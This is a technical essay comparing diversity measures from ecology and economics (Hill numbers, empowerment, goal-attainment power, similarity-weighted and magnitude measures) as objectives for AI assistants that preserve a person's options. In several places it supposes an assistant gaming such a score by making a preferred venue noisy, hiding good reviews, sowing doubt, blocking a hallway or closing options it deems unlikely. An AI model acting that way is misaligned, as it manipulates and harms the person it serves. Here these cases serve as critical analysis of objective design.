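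Hill numbers also faced a technical objection. Keylock had pointed out in 2005 that the average Hill number of several communities can exceed the Hill number of all of them together. Suppose one community has a single species, and another of the same size has a hundred equally common ones, none of them shared. At $q=1$ their Hill numbers are 1 and 100, which average 50.5, but the pooled community's Hill number is only 20. Jost replied that the entropies should be averaged first and the result converted to an effective number, which here gives 10. For options, this means averaging logarithms when a plan's outcome is uncertain, which gives extra weight to the risk of leaving the person with no choice.

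Tuomisto (2017), in *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, agrees with Jost and defines diversity as the effective number of types, treating the older indices as measures of other things. But a common unit doesn't settle how much a rare species should count. That now depends on the choice of $q$, and Leinster regards different values of $q$ as different viewpoints, none of them right or wrong. Hurlbert was right that there is no single objective ranking, though a profile at least shows the disagreement.

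### Can evenness be measured separately?

When richness and evenness diverge, an alternative is to report them as two numbers, but the usual index of evenness itself depends on richness. This index, named after the ecologist Evelyn Pielou, divides the entropy by the greatest entropy possible with that many species. *The Relation between Evenness and Diversity* (Jost, 2010) demonstrates the problem with communities in which the effective number of species is always half the actual number. Pielou's index is 0.5 with 4 species, 0.75 with 16, and 0.89 with 512, although the effective share of the species stays the same.

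Dividing the effective number by the richness gives 0.5 in all these cases, but the range of possible ratios still depends on richness. The effective number can't fall below 1, so the minimum ratio is 0.25 with 4 species and about 0.002 with 512. Jost concludes that diversity does not split into independent richness and evenness components.

Hurlbert tried to remove evenness's dependence on the number of species by rescaling each index between its lowest and highest possible values for that number. On that scale, 20 individuals divided 17, 1, 1, 1 and 20 divided 15, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 are equally uneven, because each collection is as lopsided as it can be. But the result depends on which index is rescaled. For a large collection with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the rescaled chance of meeting a different species is about 0.51, while the rescaled effective number is about 0.26. A designer who adds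 a separate bonus for evenness to an AI's objective is therefore making another choice about how to weigh evenness, and the bonus may mean something different for a short menu of options than for a long one.

### What takes the place of abundance?

An ecologist calculating Hill numbers can get $p_i$ by counting the birds in each species. An option such as a bookable pool lane has no population to count, so a designer applying Hill numbers to options needs another quantity for $p_i$.

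The simplest choice is to give every option the same weight. Eguchi (2024), in *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions*, proves that equal weights bring a Hill number to its maximum, the number of kinds. So with equal weights, the café set scores 5 and the mixed set 3 at every $q$, the same as the plain count.

Another candidate is the best attainable probability, the chance that an option comes about if the person tries for it. This is clearly relevant, but the formula for Hill numbers requires weights that add up to one, and these probabilities may not. Suppose the café, the library and the pool each open one afternoon in ten. Rescaling the three chances of 0.1 gives each option a weight of one third, and the Hill number is 3, the same as if all three opened every day.

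A designer could also weight the options by a prior over goals, which is the AI's estimate of how likely the person is to want each option. The Hill number then measures the AI's uncertainty about what the person wants. It is 3 when the AI considers the three venues equally likely and falls towards 1 as the AI learns which one the person wants. If an assistant learned that someone nearly always wants to swim, it would count barely more than one option for them, even though every venue was still open.

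That leaves the person's habits, meaning how often they actually choose each option. Habits have the practical advantage that an AI can learn them by watching. An early and influential set of experiments relied on them.

### Learning from what the person does

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper to assist another simulated agent, the leader, by increasing what they called its choice. They wanted a helper that could learn only from watching what happens, without a simulator or a list of the leader's possible actions, both of which empowerment requires. So they based all their measures on the leader's own policy $\pi_L$. If $S^{t+n}$ is the state $n$ steps ahead, the measures are:

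- discrete choice, the number of states that $S^{t+n}$ has any chance of being
- entropic choice, the entropy $H(S^{t+n}\mid \pi_L,s^t)$
- immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action, $H(\pi_L(a\mid s^t))$

Discrete choice is the Hill number at $q=0$. Entropic choice is the logarithm of the Hill number at $q=1$, with weights taken from the leader's own behaviour. Immediate choice is a shortcut that equals entropic choice one step ahead if each action is certain to lead to a different state.

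In the grid with the switch-operated door, the helper learned to hold the door open if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another grid, the leader wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end hallway, and the helper only had to stay out of the way. But when the helper looked only a short way ahead and gave the future a high weight, it stood in the entrance and permanently kept the leader out. A hallway allows few moves, so blocking it kept the leader where more moves were available but also kept the leader from the apple.

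A longer look-ahead solved the problem in that grid. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried the empowerment method of Du and colleagues with every look-ahead from 1 to 12 steps. It opened the door only with 2 to 5 steps and left the hallway clear only with 1 or 2, so only the 2-step look-ahead passed both tests. They suspected that the failures came from the method's stand-in for empowerment, which partly measures the helper's own options.

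Larger tests used immediate choice because the other measures took too much computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper that maximised the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that received the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from three pursuers. The leader was caught less often when the helpers maximised its immediate choice than when they shared its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the choice score giving the helpers feedback at every step, whereas the shared reward changed mainly when a pursuer caught the leader.

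The method also worked in a test with no map. Two consumers each wanted two of three resources, and a helper handed out one unit of each resource per round. When the helper acted at random, the consumers failed 34% of the time to get what they reached for. The failure rate was 7% to 8% when the helper maximised their choice, and 8% when it was trained on their actual rewards.

These are good results for a helper that knows nothing about goals, but the games suited the measure. In the foraging game, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55% of its maximum with a cooperative partner and 19% with a random one. The score was low when the leader stood beside an apple waiting for a partner. The leader knew exactly what it wanted and was also stuck, and the measure can't distinguish being certain from being stuck. Also, in the foraging and tag games the helper's reward came directly from the leader's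 policy, so those games did not test whether a helper could learn the score by watching.

### Decided people and random outcomes

For a person who is free to pick any of several options, entropic choice is the entropy of their picks. Like the effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it gives someone with the mixed set 1.58 bits if they are undecided and equally likely to pick any option, and zero if they always go to the café. The score therefore depends as much on the person's indecision as on their options, and an assistant can raise it without adding options.

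To see what this would reward, suppose a person picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is how much they like it and $\beta$ is how reliably they act on their liking. Franzmeyer and colleagues assumed a leader who chooses this way. At first the person can choose the library or the pool, and they like both equally, so they pick each half the time. The assistant then adds a café booking, which the person likes enough to choose eight times as often as either of the others. Later the café becomes noisy, and the person likes it only as much as the other two.

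| Situation | Chances under the person's own habits | Entropic choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library and pool | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Much-preferred café added | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Café becomes noisy | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |

Adding the place the person likes best lowers entropic choice, and spoiling that place with noise raises the score by two-thirds of a bit. An assistant that maximised this measure would have a reason to make the noise. It could also increase the score by hiding good reviews or raising doubts, since anything that makes a person less sure spreads out their choices.

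The experiments couldn't have revealed an assistant that works by persuasion, because the leader's policy determined the leader's action in each state and the helper could only change the state. But the blocked hallway comes from the same flaw, since the helper treated the path to a definite goal as a loss of choice.

Empowerment avoids the problem because its maximisation replaces the person's own distribution over actions with the most informative one. A decided person and an undecided one with the same three bookings therefore both have 1.58 bits. But empowerment also stays at 1.58 bits when the café becomes noisy, so it would give an assistant no reason to make or stop the noise.

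Entropic choice also counts random variation in outcomes as choice. If a shuttle takes its passengers to the library or the pool at random, a person who always boards it has one bit of entropic choice, even though they have no control over where they go. Their empowerment over that ride is zero, because empowerment excludes variation due to chance.

Randomness can attract an AI that maximises entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated agents that seek varied actions and, to an adjustable degree, unpredictable results. In one room of their four-room grid, any move sent the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents that gave more weight to unpredictable results were more attracted to this room, although changing how far ahead they looked could make them avoid it. These agents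 sought variety for themselves, but an assistant whose objective rewarded unpredictable results for a person would have a reason to lead that person into such a room.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham ask how likely the person would be to get to the pool if swimming were the goal, rather than how often the person goes there. The AI therefore needs a model of how people act on each goal they might have, including their mistakes, but it doesn't need to estimate which goal a particular person has.

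A goal here is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The capability $C_g(s)$ is the probability that someone in state $s$ who is pursuing goal $g$ attains it, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta},\qquad \zeta>1$$

and the sum inside the logarithm is the effective number of goals the person can attain. If the café is certain, and the library and the pool each open on half of all afternoons, the capabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With $\zeta=2$ and no discount, the sum is $1+0.25+0.25=1.5$ effective goals, or about 0.58 bits.

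Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from seven axioms. Four of them make the measure depend on a sum over goals:

1. Only the capabilities matter, and not which goal each belongs to.
2. Power changes smoothly with the capabilities, and raising any of them raises it.
3. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher.
4. Adding a goal the person has no chance of attaining changes nothing.

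The remaining three axioms determine the shape of the formula. Under the reliability axiom, moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so each goal's contribution must grow at an increasing rate with its capability. Under the delay axiom, discounting every capability by the same factor never changes a ranking. Logarithms and negative powers would also satisfy this, but they are undefined at zero, which is the capability of an unattainable goal. That leaves $C^\zeta$ with $\zeta$ above 1. Under the last axiom, power across independent parts of life is the sum of the power in each part. Someone who can choose any of three venues and, separately, any of four dinners has twelve combinations, and the formula needs a logarithm because only a logarithm turns the product of 3 and 4 into a sum.

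Like the plain count, the first axiom does not account for how similar the options are. Five tables, each attainable with certainty, count as five effective goals even if they are nearly identical. Heitzig and Potham warn that goals with many variations can distort their measure.

### Why reliability is not evenness

With $\zeta=2$, the effective number of goals is a sum of squares. The Hill number at $q=2$ is one divided by a sum of the same form, so the two measures can rank plans in opposite orders.

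Suppose an assistant can arrange for the library to open every afternoon if the pool closes permanently. The capabilities change from 1, 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1, 0. The effective number of attainable goals rises from 1.5 to 2, but the Hill number at $q=2$, calculated after rescaling the capabilities into weights, falls from about 2.67 to 2.

The contrast is sharper when the person has no control. If a driver drops them at one of the three venues at random, each venue has a weight of one third and the Hill number is 3, but Heitzig and Potham's measure gives $3\times(1/3)^2$, or one third of a goal. Outcomes are most even when each of the three kinds has a weight of one third. Reliability describes whether the person gets the outcome they are trying for, so the ideal is a capability of 1 for every venue. The capabilities need not add up to one because each assumes a different goal.

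The pool example also shows why the reliability axiom is disputable. If the person is equally likely to want any of the three venues, their chance of getting what they want is two in three whether the pool is open or closed, yet the axiom requires the AI to close it. Heitzig and Potham argue that someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than someone who can choose between two coin tosses, which is plausible when a person has to make plans. But closing the pool reduces the chance of success from one in two to zero for someone who wants to swim.

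The measure favours reliable options more strongly as $\zeta$ increases. Two certain options count as 2 effective goals at any value of $\zeta$. One certain option and three that each work half the time count as 1.75 at $\zeta=2$ and about 2.06 at $\zeta=1.5$, so this second set ranks below the two certain options at $\zeta=2$ but above them at $\zeta=1.5$.

Heitzig and Potham argue for $\zeta=2$ by symmetry. With $k$ possible outcomes, a person who controls which one occurs has $\log_2 k$ bits, and a person for whom the same outcome always occurs has zero. When chance alone picks the outcome, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. If we treat this as nature having all the power and the person none, the value should be as far below zero as full control is above it, which requires $\zeta=2$. The argument supports 2 as a convenient default more than as a fact about people, and a designer who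 valued unreliable options more could reasonably choose a lower $\zeta$.

The measure is closely related to empowerment. When a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and each outcome counts as a separate goal, their capability for a goal is the highest probability with which they can reach it. Heitzig and Potham prove that in this case, with $\zeta=1$, their measure is never below empowerment. Suppose the person can walk to the café or board the random shuttle. Empowerment is one bit, because the person controls whether they end up at the café or somewhere else. At $\zeta=1$ Heitzig and Potham's measure is also one bit, since the capabilities 1, 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 2. At $\zeta=2$ it falls to 0.58 bits, because the person can't rely on the shuttle to reach either of its destinations.

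### Menus and confirmations

A person's own mistakes can make an option unreliable too. In Heitzig and Potham's example, someone wants one item on a menu of $k$ and picks it with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The effective number of attainable goals is $k$ times this probability to the power $\zeta$. Adding an item raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the product is greatest at about

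$$k=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, the best menu has 19 items. An assistant that maximised plain empowerment would keep adding items for ever.

Nineteen items may still be too many. The person would pick the item they wanted only 53% of the time, which most people would call a bad menu, yet it scores about 5.3 effective goals. With five items they would succeed 83% of the time, but the score would be only about 3.5. A more careful person would succeed no more often on their best menu, because at $\zeta=2$ the best menu gets longer as $\beta$ rises, and the success rate on it falls towards one half. The result also depends on having $\zeta$ above 1, because at $\zeta=1$ longer menus always score higher. The model also treats every wrong item as equally tempting and equally bad, so picking table two instead of table three counts as just as bad as ending up in the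 pool.

The same reasoning favors an AI that checks before it acts. Suppose a person wants either A or B and makes a mistake at 10% of steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the AI obeys the first instruction, the capability for each goal is 0.89. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers don't match, the capability rises to 0.96. With $\zeta=2$, the effective number of goals rises from 1.59 to 1.86. A second confirmation lowers that number slightly, because it adds delay and the person may make a mistake while confirming. Heitzig and Potham have proved such results only for small models like this one, and they leave experiments to later work.

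### Bringing goals back in

Heitzig and Potham's sum gives every possible goal the same weight. They suggest that a designer could instead use an average weighted by a prior over the person's goals, which the AI updates as it learns. An AI that learned quickly would behave like an ordinary assistant that infers goals, while one that learned slowly would stay close to counting options.

A prior works much better here than it did as a replacement for abundance. Suppose the AI thinks the person wants the café with probability 0.8 and the library or the pool with probability 0.1 each. If the person can reach all three with certainty, the average probability of success, weighted by the prior, is 1 whatever the prior is, so the AI gains nothing by making the person less decided or by staying ignorant of what they want. Losing the pool lowers the average to 0.9, a loss of 0.15 bits. Losing the café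 lowers it to 0.2, a loss of 2.32 bits.

But the protection for unlikely goals now depends on how accurate the prior is. If the AI becomes 98% sure that the person wants the café, closing both the library and the pool lowers the measure by only 0.03 bits, and a small gain elsewhere in the AI's objective would justify closing them. If the AI is wrong, it has made the mistake that counting options was supposed to prevent. A designer could limit the damage by giving every goal a minimum weight, but the AI would then also protect options that the person will never use.

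## Counting similar options as less than separate ones

The plain count, empowerment and the equal-weight Hill numbers all rank a choice among five café tables above a choice among the café, the library and the pool, because none of them accounts for how similar the options are. Economists and ecologists have proposed several measures that do. Some require only a list of which options are alike, while others require a numerical similarity score for every pair.

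### Similar or not

Ten years after deriving the plain count, Pattanaik and Xu published a rule that needs only a yes-or-no judgment of whether each pair of options is similar. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) describes the rule. It divides a set into the fewest groups possible where all the options in each group are similar to each other. The number of groups is the set's score. The five tables form one group and the three venues form three, so the mixed set scores higher, 3 to 1. A train and a red car form two groups, while a red car and a blue car form one.

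Pattanaik and Xu again derived the rule from three axioms. They kept the first axiom of the plain count, which ranks all sets with a single option equally. Under the second, adding an option to a set whose options are all similar to each other increases diversity if the new option is dissimilar to at least one of them, and leaves diversity unchanged otherwise. The third replaces Independence, which had required a red car to add as much to a set containing a blue car as to one containing a train. When two sets grow, their ranking now has to carry over to the larger sets only if the additions to the first set increase its number of groups.

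Two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose someone has dinner bookings at 6:00, 6:30 and 7:00, and bookings half an hour apart are similar but bookings an hour apart are not. The three bookings need two groups, and so do the 6:00 and 7:00 bookings alone. An assistant could therefore cancel the 6:30 booking without lowering the score, but cancelling the 7:00 one instead would halve it.

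The main weakness of classing each pair of options as either similar or dissimilar is that it ignores how different they are. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus get the same score as a blue train and a glass of red wine. If every pair in a set counts as dissimilar, the rule simply counts the options.

### Ranking the pairs

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, wanted to allow for degrees without asking for numbers. They argue that most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Their method therefore starts from a ranking of all pairs by how dissimilar they are. They propose three axioms:

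1. Sets of two options rank in the same order as the pairs themselves.
2. Adding an option never reduces diversity.
3. If a set is at least as diverse as $B$ and $C$ together, $B$ and $D$ together, and $C$ and $D$ together, it is at least as diverse as all three together.

Only one ranking satisfies these axioms. It compares the most dissimilar pair in each set and ignores everything else.

In their own example of four ways to travel between two cities, going on foot and taking the train are the most dissimilar. The rule therefore wrongly ranks having only those two options as equal to having foot, train, car and bicycle. This happens because no pair among the four is more diverse than foot and train, and the third axiom extends that comparison to the whole set. In the same way, if the café and the pool are the most dissimilar of the three venues, cancelling the library does not lower the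 ranking of the set of options.

Bervoets and Gravel also consider breaking ties by the second most dissimilar pair, then the third, and so on. Under this rule, having all four ways of travelling ranks above having only foot and train. But the most dissimilar pairs are still compared first, so a set of twenty options ranks below any two options that differ even slightly more than its own most dissimilar pair.

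Klemisch-Ahlert's proposal to measure freedom by the range that a set of options spans has a similar problem. Van Hees objects that, by this measure, a country allowing every political opinion except those of the extreme right would have less freedom of speech than one allowing only the two extremes. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this kind of result for speech, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express. That defence is much weaker for a free afternoon, since someone who wants to read in the library gains little from a choice between coffee and swimming.

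### Adding up distances

Van Hees replaced Independence with a condition that ties an option's value to its distance from the options already there. This condition requires a numerical distance between every two options, and Van Hees showed that simple versions of it lead to contradictions.

Suppose a person could take a holiday in Greece of one, two, three or four weeks, and we rank sets of these options by how much choice they offer. We measure the distance from an option to a set by the set's nearest member. If two sets tie, adding the same option to both should put the set it is farther from ahead. If one set is already ahead and the new option is at least as far from it as from the other, it should stay ahead. Sets with one option tie, so $\{1\}\sim\{4\}$. Three weeks is farther from one than from four, so $\{1,3\}\succ\{3,4\}$. Two weeks is one week from the nearest member of each of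 these sets, so $\{1,2,3\}\succ\{2,3,4\}$. But if we add two weeks first, we get $\{2,4\}\succ\{1,2\}$, and adding three weeks then gives $\{2,3,4\}\succ\{1,2,3\}$, which contradicts the first ranking.

Measuring distance by the farthest member leads to a similar contradiction. Adding up the distances to all members allows a consistent ranking, but it can favour near-duplicates over clearly different options. For someone who can already choose 7 or 21 days, a 6-day holiday adds distances of 1 and 15, a total of 16, while a 14-day holiday adds 7 and 7, a total of 14. The 6-day holiday therefore adds more, although it is almost the same as the 7-day one. Van Hees proved that a ranking based on summed or average distances can't also satisfy a modest requirement that near-duplicates never add more than clearly different options.

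The economist Martin Weitzman had proposed a measure in 1992 that avoids the contradiction. A single option scores zero, and for larger sets

$$V(S)=\max_{i\in S}\big[V(S\setminus i)+d(i,S\setminus i)\big]$$

where $S\setminus i$ is the set without option $i$, and $d(i,S\setminus i)$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest remaining neighbour. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001), in *The Measurement of Diversity*, proved that a simpler procedure gives the same number. Find the two closest options, remove whichever of them is closer to the rest, write down the distance between the two, and repeat until one option is left. The score is the sum of the distances.

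In their example, the distances among four options are $xz=1$, $xy=xw=yw=2$, $yz=3$ and $zw=4$. The closest pair is $x$ and $z$. We remove $x$, because it is closer than $z$ to the other two options, and write down the pair's distance, 1. The closest remaining pair is $y$ and $w$. We remove $y$, because it is closer than $w$ to $z$, and write down 2. That leaves $z$ and $w$, which are 4 apart, so the total is $1+2+4=7$.

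The holiday argument doesn't work against this measure. Bossert and colleagues' version of Independence applies only when the procedure could remove each added option first from its set. The procedure removes two weeks first from $\{1,2,3\}$, but it removes three weeks first from $\{2,3,4\}$. Weitzman's measure gives both sets a score of 3.

Suppose any two café tables are 0.1 apart and any two venues are 1 apart. The café set scores $4\times0.1=0.4$ and the mixed set scores 2. A sixth table would add 0.1 to the café set, the pool would add 1, and an exact copy of a table would add nothing.

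But small distances add up without limit. Twenty-two tables score 2.1, more than the three venues, so an assistant that could book tables easily enough would still fill the afternoon with them. Dowden (2018), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, found a subtler fault: an option's contribution depends only on its nearest neighbour. In Dowden's example, $B$ and $C$ are equally far from $A$, but $B$ is farther than $C$ from $F$. The set $\{A,B,F\}$ therefore looks more spread out than $\{A,C,F\}$, yet both score 30.

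### Magnitude

The mathematical biologists Solow and Polasky wanted to measure how useful a collection of species might turn out to be, for example in providing a future cure for a disease. This is close to the problem of keeping options open for a person whose wishes are unknown. Willerton (2025), in *Metric-like spaces as enriched categories*, explains their method, which first turns each distance into a similarity:

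$$Z_{ij}=e^{-\theta d_{ij}}$$

The similarity is 1 when the distance is zero and approaches 0 as the distance grows, and $\theta$ sets how quickly it falls. The table of all these values, $Z$, is the similarity matrix. The next step is to find a weight $w_j$ for each option so that

$$\sum_j Z_{ij}w_j=1\quad\text{for every option }i$$

The score is the sum of the weights. Solow and Polasky interpreted it as an effective number of species. The mathematician Tom Leinster later arrived at the same quantity from category theory, and it became known as magnitude.

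Suppose the five tables have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Each table's weight must satisfy $w(1+4\times0.9)=1$, so it is about 0.217, and the five together count as 1.09 options. A sixth table raises the total by only 0.004. Adding the pool instead of a sixth table, with a similarity of 0.1 to every table, raises the total to 1.89. Any number of tables at this similarity counts as less than $1/0.9$, or about 1.11, so they can't accumulate as they do under Weitzman's measure.

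Magnitude can also change sharply, and even become negative, when similarities change slightly. *Spread* (Willerton, 2012) discusses five options arranged as a group of three and a group of two. The similarity is $s$ between options in different groups and $s^2$ between options in the same group. The five options have a magnitude of about 2.9 when $s$ is 0.70 and $-2.1$ when $s$ is 0.71. At $s=1/\sqrt2$, which lies between these values, no suitable weights exist and the magnitude is undefined. An assistant that maximised magnitude could have strong reasons to make tiny changes near such a point.

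This can't happen when the distances between options are Euclidean. The magnitude then always exists, and adding an option never lowers it. Even when magnitude has these properties, it can be the same for two sets that differ in spread. Willerton compares options arranged in a line with options arranged in a star, where one option is at the centre and all the others are one step from it. With ten options in each, the ends of the line are nine steps apart, but no two options in the star are more than two steps apart. If each step has length 1 and $\theta=1$, both arrangements have a magnitude of 5.16.

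### Hill numbers with similarity

In 2012 Leinster and the mathematical biologist Christina Cobbold added similarity to the Hill numbers. If $p_i$ is the weight of option $i$, and the weights sum to one, their measure is

$${}^qD^Z=\left(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{1/(1-q)},\qquad (Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

with a limit at $q=1$, as before. The quantity $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between option $i$ and an option drawn at random according to the weights. Leinster calls it the option's ordinariness. The score is an average of $1/(Zp)_i$ over the options, and $q$ determines which kind of average. When different options have a similarity of zero, an option's ordinariness is just its own weight and the formula gives the ordinary Hill numbers.

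With equal weights, each café table has an ordinariness of $(1+4\times0.9)/5=0.92$. All five values are equal, so the kind of average doesn't matter, and the café set scores $1/0.92$, or about 1.09, at every $q$. If the similarity between any two venues is 0.1, each has an ordinariness of $(1+2\times0.1)/3=0.4$, and the mixed set scores 2.5.

The measure also gives sensible results when we combine sets. Leinster proves that if several groups have equal total weight and equal diversity, and options in different groups have nothing in common, the diversity of the whole is the diversity of one group times the number of groups. Three wholly dissimilar venues with five tables each would score about 3.26, three times the score of one venue (about 1.09).

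But the result depends on the similarity we choose. In the following table, the mixed set stays at 2.5 and only the similarity between café tables changes.

| Similarity between tables | Score of the café set | Higher-ranked set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Mixed |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | Mixed |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | Mixed |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | Tie |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | Café |
| 0 | 5.00 | Café |

The ranking reverses when the similarity falls below 0.25, so whoever sets that figure decides which bookings the assistant makes. Someone who thinks of an afternoon in terms of activities might choose 0.9, while someone who cares about noise, daylight and privacy might choose 0.2, and the formula provides no way to decide between them.

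Equal weights cause another problem when one option has more copies than another. Suppose a set contains four copies of one option and one wholly different option, each with a weight of 0.2. A person choosing from this set has two different options, however many copies there are. Each copy has an ordinariness of 0.8 and the other option has 0.2, so the score is 2 at $q=0$ but falls to 1.65 at $q=1$ and 1.47 at $q=2$.

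Using $q=0$ solves this for exact copies but not for near-duplicates. Willerton calls the score at $q=0$ with equal weights the spread. Unlike magnitude, the spread always exists and lies between 1 and the number of options. It also gives the line and the star different scores, 5.12 and 3.90. But near-duplicates can lower it. One café table and the pool, with a similarity of 0.1, have a spread of 1.82. Adding four nearly identical tables lowers it to 1.73, although the person can still do everything they could before. At $q=2$, the same addition lowers the score further, to 1.44.

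### Choosing the weights that give the highest score

Options have no natural abundances to use as weights, but we can use the weights that maximize the score. Leinster proved that if the similarity matrix is symmetric, so that $i$ is as similar to $j$ as $j$ is to $i$, some set of weights gives the highest score at every $q$. That highest score, the maximum diversity, is also the same for every $q$.

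At $q=2$ the result is easy to interpret:

$$D_{\max}=\frac{1}{\min_p\sum_{i,j}Z_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j}$$

The sum is the average similarity between two options drawn independently at random, so the maximum diversity is one divided by the lowest average similarity possible under any choice of weights.

Leinster's example is a pond with two species of frog and one of newt. The frogs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to the newt. Ignoring the similarities would make the best weights a third each, and treating the frogs as identical would give each frog a quarter and the newt a half. With the similarities given, the best weights are 0.261 for each frog and 0.478 for the newt.

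Maximum diversity suits options because it measures what is available without assuming how often the person will choose each option. For the four copies and one different option, the weights that maximize diversity give the copies half the total between them, and the score is 2. Adding an option cannot lower the score, because its weight can be zero. One table and the pool still score 1.82, but adding four more tables now raises the score slightly, to 1.89. Empowerment is a similar maximum, taken over the ways a person could choose their actions. When each action has only one possible result and different results have nothing in common, empowerment is the logarithm of the maximum diversity.

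Calculating the maximum can be slow. Leinster's general method checks every subset of the options, finds those whose magnitude comes from non-negative weights, and takes the largest of these magnitudes. Each extra option doubles the number of subsets, though an ordinary laptop handled 25 options in a few seconds. The calculation is much easier when similarities come from Euclidean distances, because minimising the average similarity is then a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.

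With yes-or-no similarities, the maximum diversity is the size of the largest collection of options in which no two are similar. This can differ from Pattanaik and Xu's number of groups. For example, if five colours form a ring and each is similar only to its two neighbours, Pattanaik and Xu's rule gives 3, because it takes three groups to cover the colours. The maximum diversity is 2, because any three colours include two that are similar.

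An option can also add nothing to maximum diversity. Suppose the café and the library have a similarity of 0.4, and the library opens its own café, which has a similarity of 0.8 to each of them. The weights that maximize diversity assign zero to the library's café, so the maximum stays at 1.43. An assistant could then close the library's café without lowering the maximum, even if it were the only place where the person could read library books over coffee.

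The theorem also fails when similarity is stronger in one direction than the other. A refundable ticket can replace a non-refundable one for most purposes, but the reverse is not true. Leinster gives an example with two options whose similarity is 0.5 in one direction and 0 in the other. The highest possible score is then 1.6 at $q=2$ but 1.5 for very large $q$, and the two maximums require different weights.

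### Three axioms and their cost

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they measure how varied a set of recommendations, images or molecules is. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2025), in *Measuring Diversity*, proposed three axioms for collections of a fixed size:

1. Monotonicity: increasing any distance while the others stay the same increases diversity.
2. Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with something not already in the collection increases diversity.
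3. Continuity: diversity changes smoothly with the distances, without sudden jumps.

They checked 14 existing measures, and none satisfied all three axioms. The table shows some of the most familiar.

| Measure | Monotonicity | Uniqueness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between items | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest distance | No | No | Yes |
| Smallest distance | No | No | Yes |
| Share of items that are distinct | No | Yes | No |
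| Determinant of the similarity matrix | No | No | Yes |
| Vendi Score | No | No | Yes |
| Leinster and Cobbold's measure, equal weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Some of the failures are large. The average distance between 16 points in a square with sides of length 1 is greatest when four points are stacked at each corner. That arrangement scores 0.91, while points spread evenly score 0.71. The Vendi Score, a newer measure, applies the Hill formula at $q=1$ to the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extended it to other values of $q$. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found a case with three points on a circle where moving one farther from both others lowers the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916.

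Leinster and Cobbold's measure fails uniqueness because the options have equal weights. In the counterexample, the middle of three options has a similarity of 0.92 to the third and 0.45 to the first, while the first and third have a similarity of only 0.07. Turning the middle option into a copy of the third leaves a person with one fewer distinct option, but it raises the score at $q=2$ from 1.53 to 1.70 because the middle option's similarity to the first falls from 0.45 to 0.07.

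Maximum diversity, which was not among the 14, can't rise in this case, because turning an option into a copy of another has the same effect as deleting it. It is continuous and satisfies weaker versions of monotonicity and uniqueness, which require only that diversity not fall. The library's café shows why it fails the strict versions, which require diversity to rise. The weaker versions may be enough for a person's options, though an assistant would then sometimes have no reason to protect a distinct option.

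Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three axioms. For each number $k$ from two upwards, one of them finds the $k$ items whose pairwise distances have the largest product, then adds up these products. Any product that includes two copies of the same item is zero, so a duplicate adds nothing. Both measures are NP-hard to compute, which means that no known method is fast for every large collection. They might still be usable for a list of a hundred recommendations, but in 2025 Mironov and Prokhorenkova left open whether any measure that satisfies the axioms is practical in general.

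Dowden had already constructed measures in 2018 that satisfy essentially the same requirements, although calculating them directly also means searching exponentially many subsets. Mironov and Prokhorenkova's axioms are not sufficient, because one of Dowden's measures gives a score of 2 to three points that are all 1 apart, but about 2.32 to three points in a line with pairwise distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, even though the first arrangement is more evenly spread. The axioms also don't help choose between five tables and three venues, because they only compare collections of the same size.

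### Where the similarities come from

All these measures take the similarities as given. Bossert and colleagues suggest that the similarities should come from objective judgement or social norms rather than individual opinions. For example, we could decide whether two political parties are similar by comparing their positions on tax, education and defence. This would work for a public menu, but an assistant serving someone who uses a wheelchair may need to know that, for that person, a table near the door is very different from the others.

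Ecologists measure similarity in several ways and don't treat any one of them as correct. Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014) explain in *How to partition diversity* that the same formula gives an effective number of functional groups, lineages or genetic sequences, depending on which kind of similarity we enter. The options for a free afternoon could likewise have one score based on the activities and another based on who the person would be with. Other approaches account for similarity at a different point. For example, attribute-based diversity starts from the features that options share, some side-effect penalties are smaller when states similar to the lost one remain reachable, and clone-robust weights limit how much near-duplicates can add.

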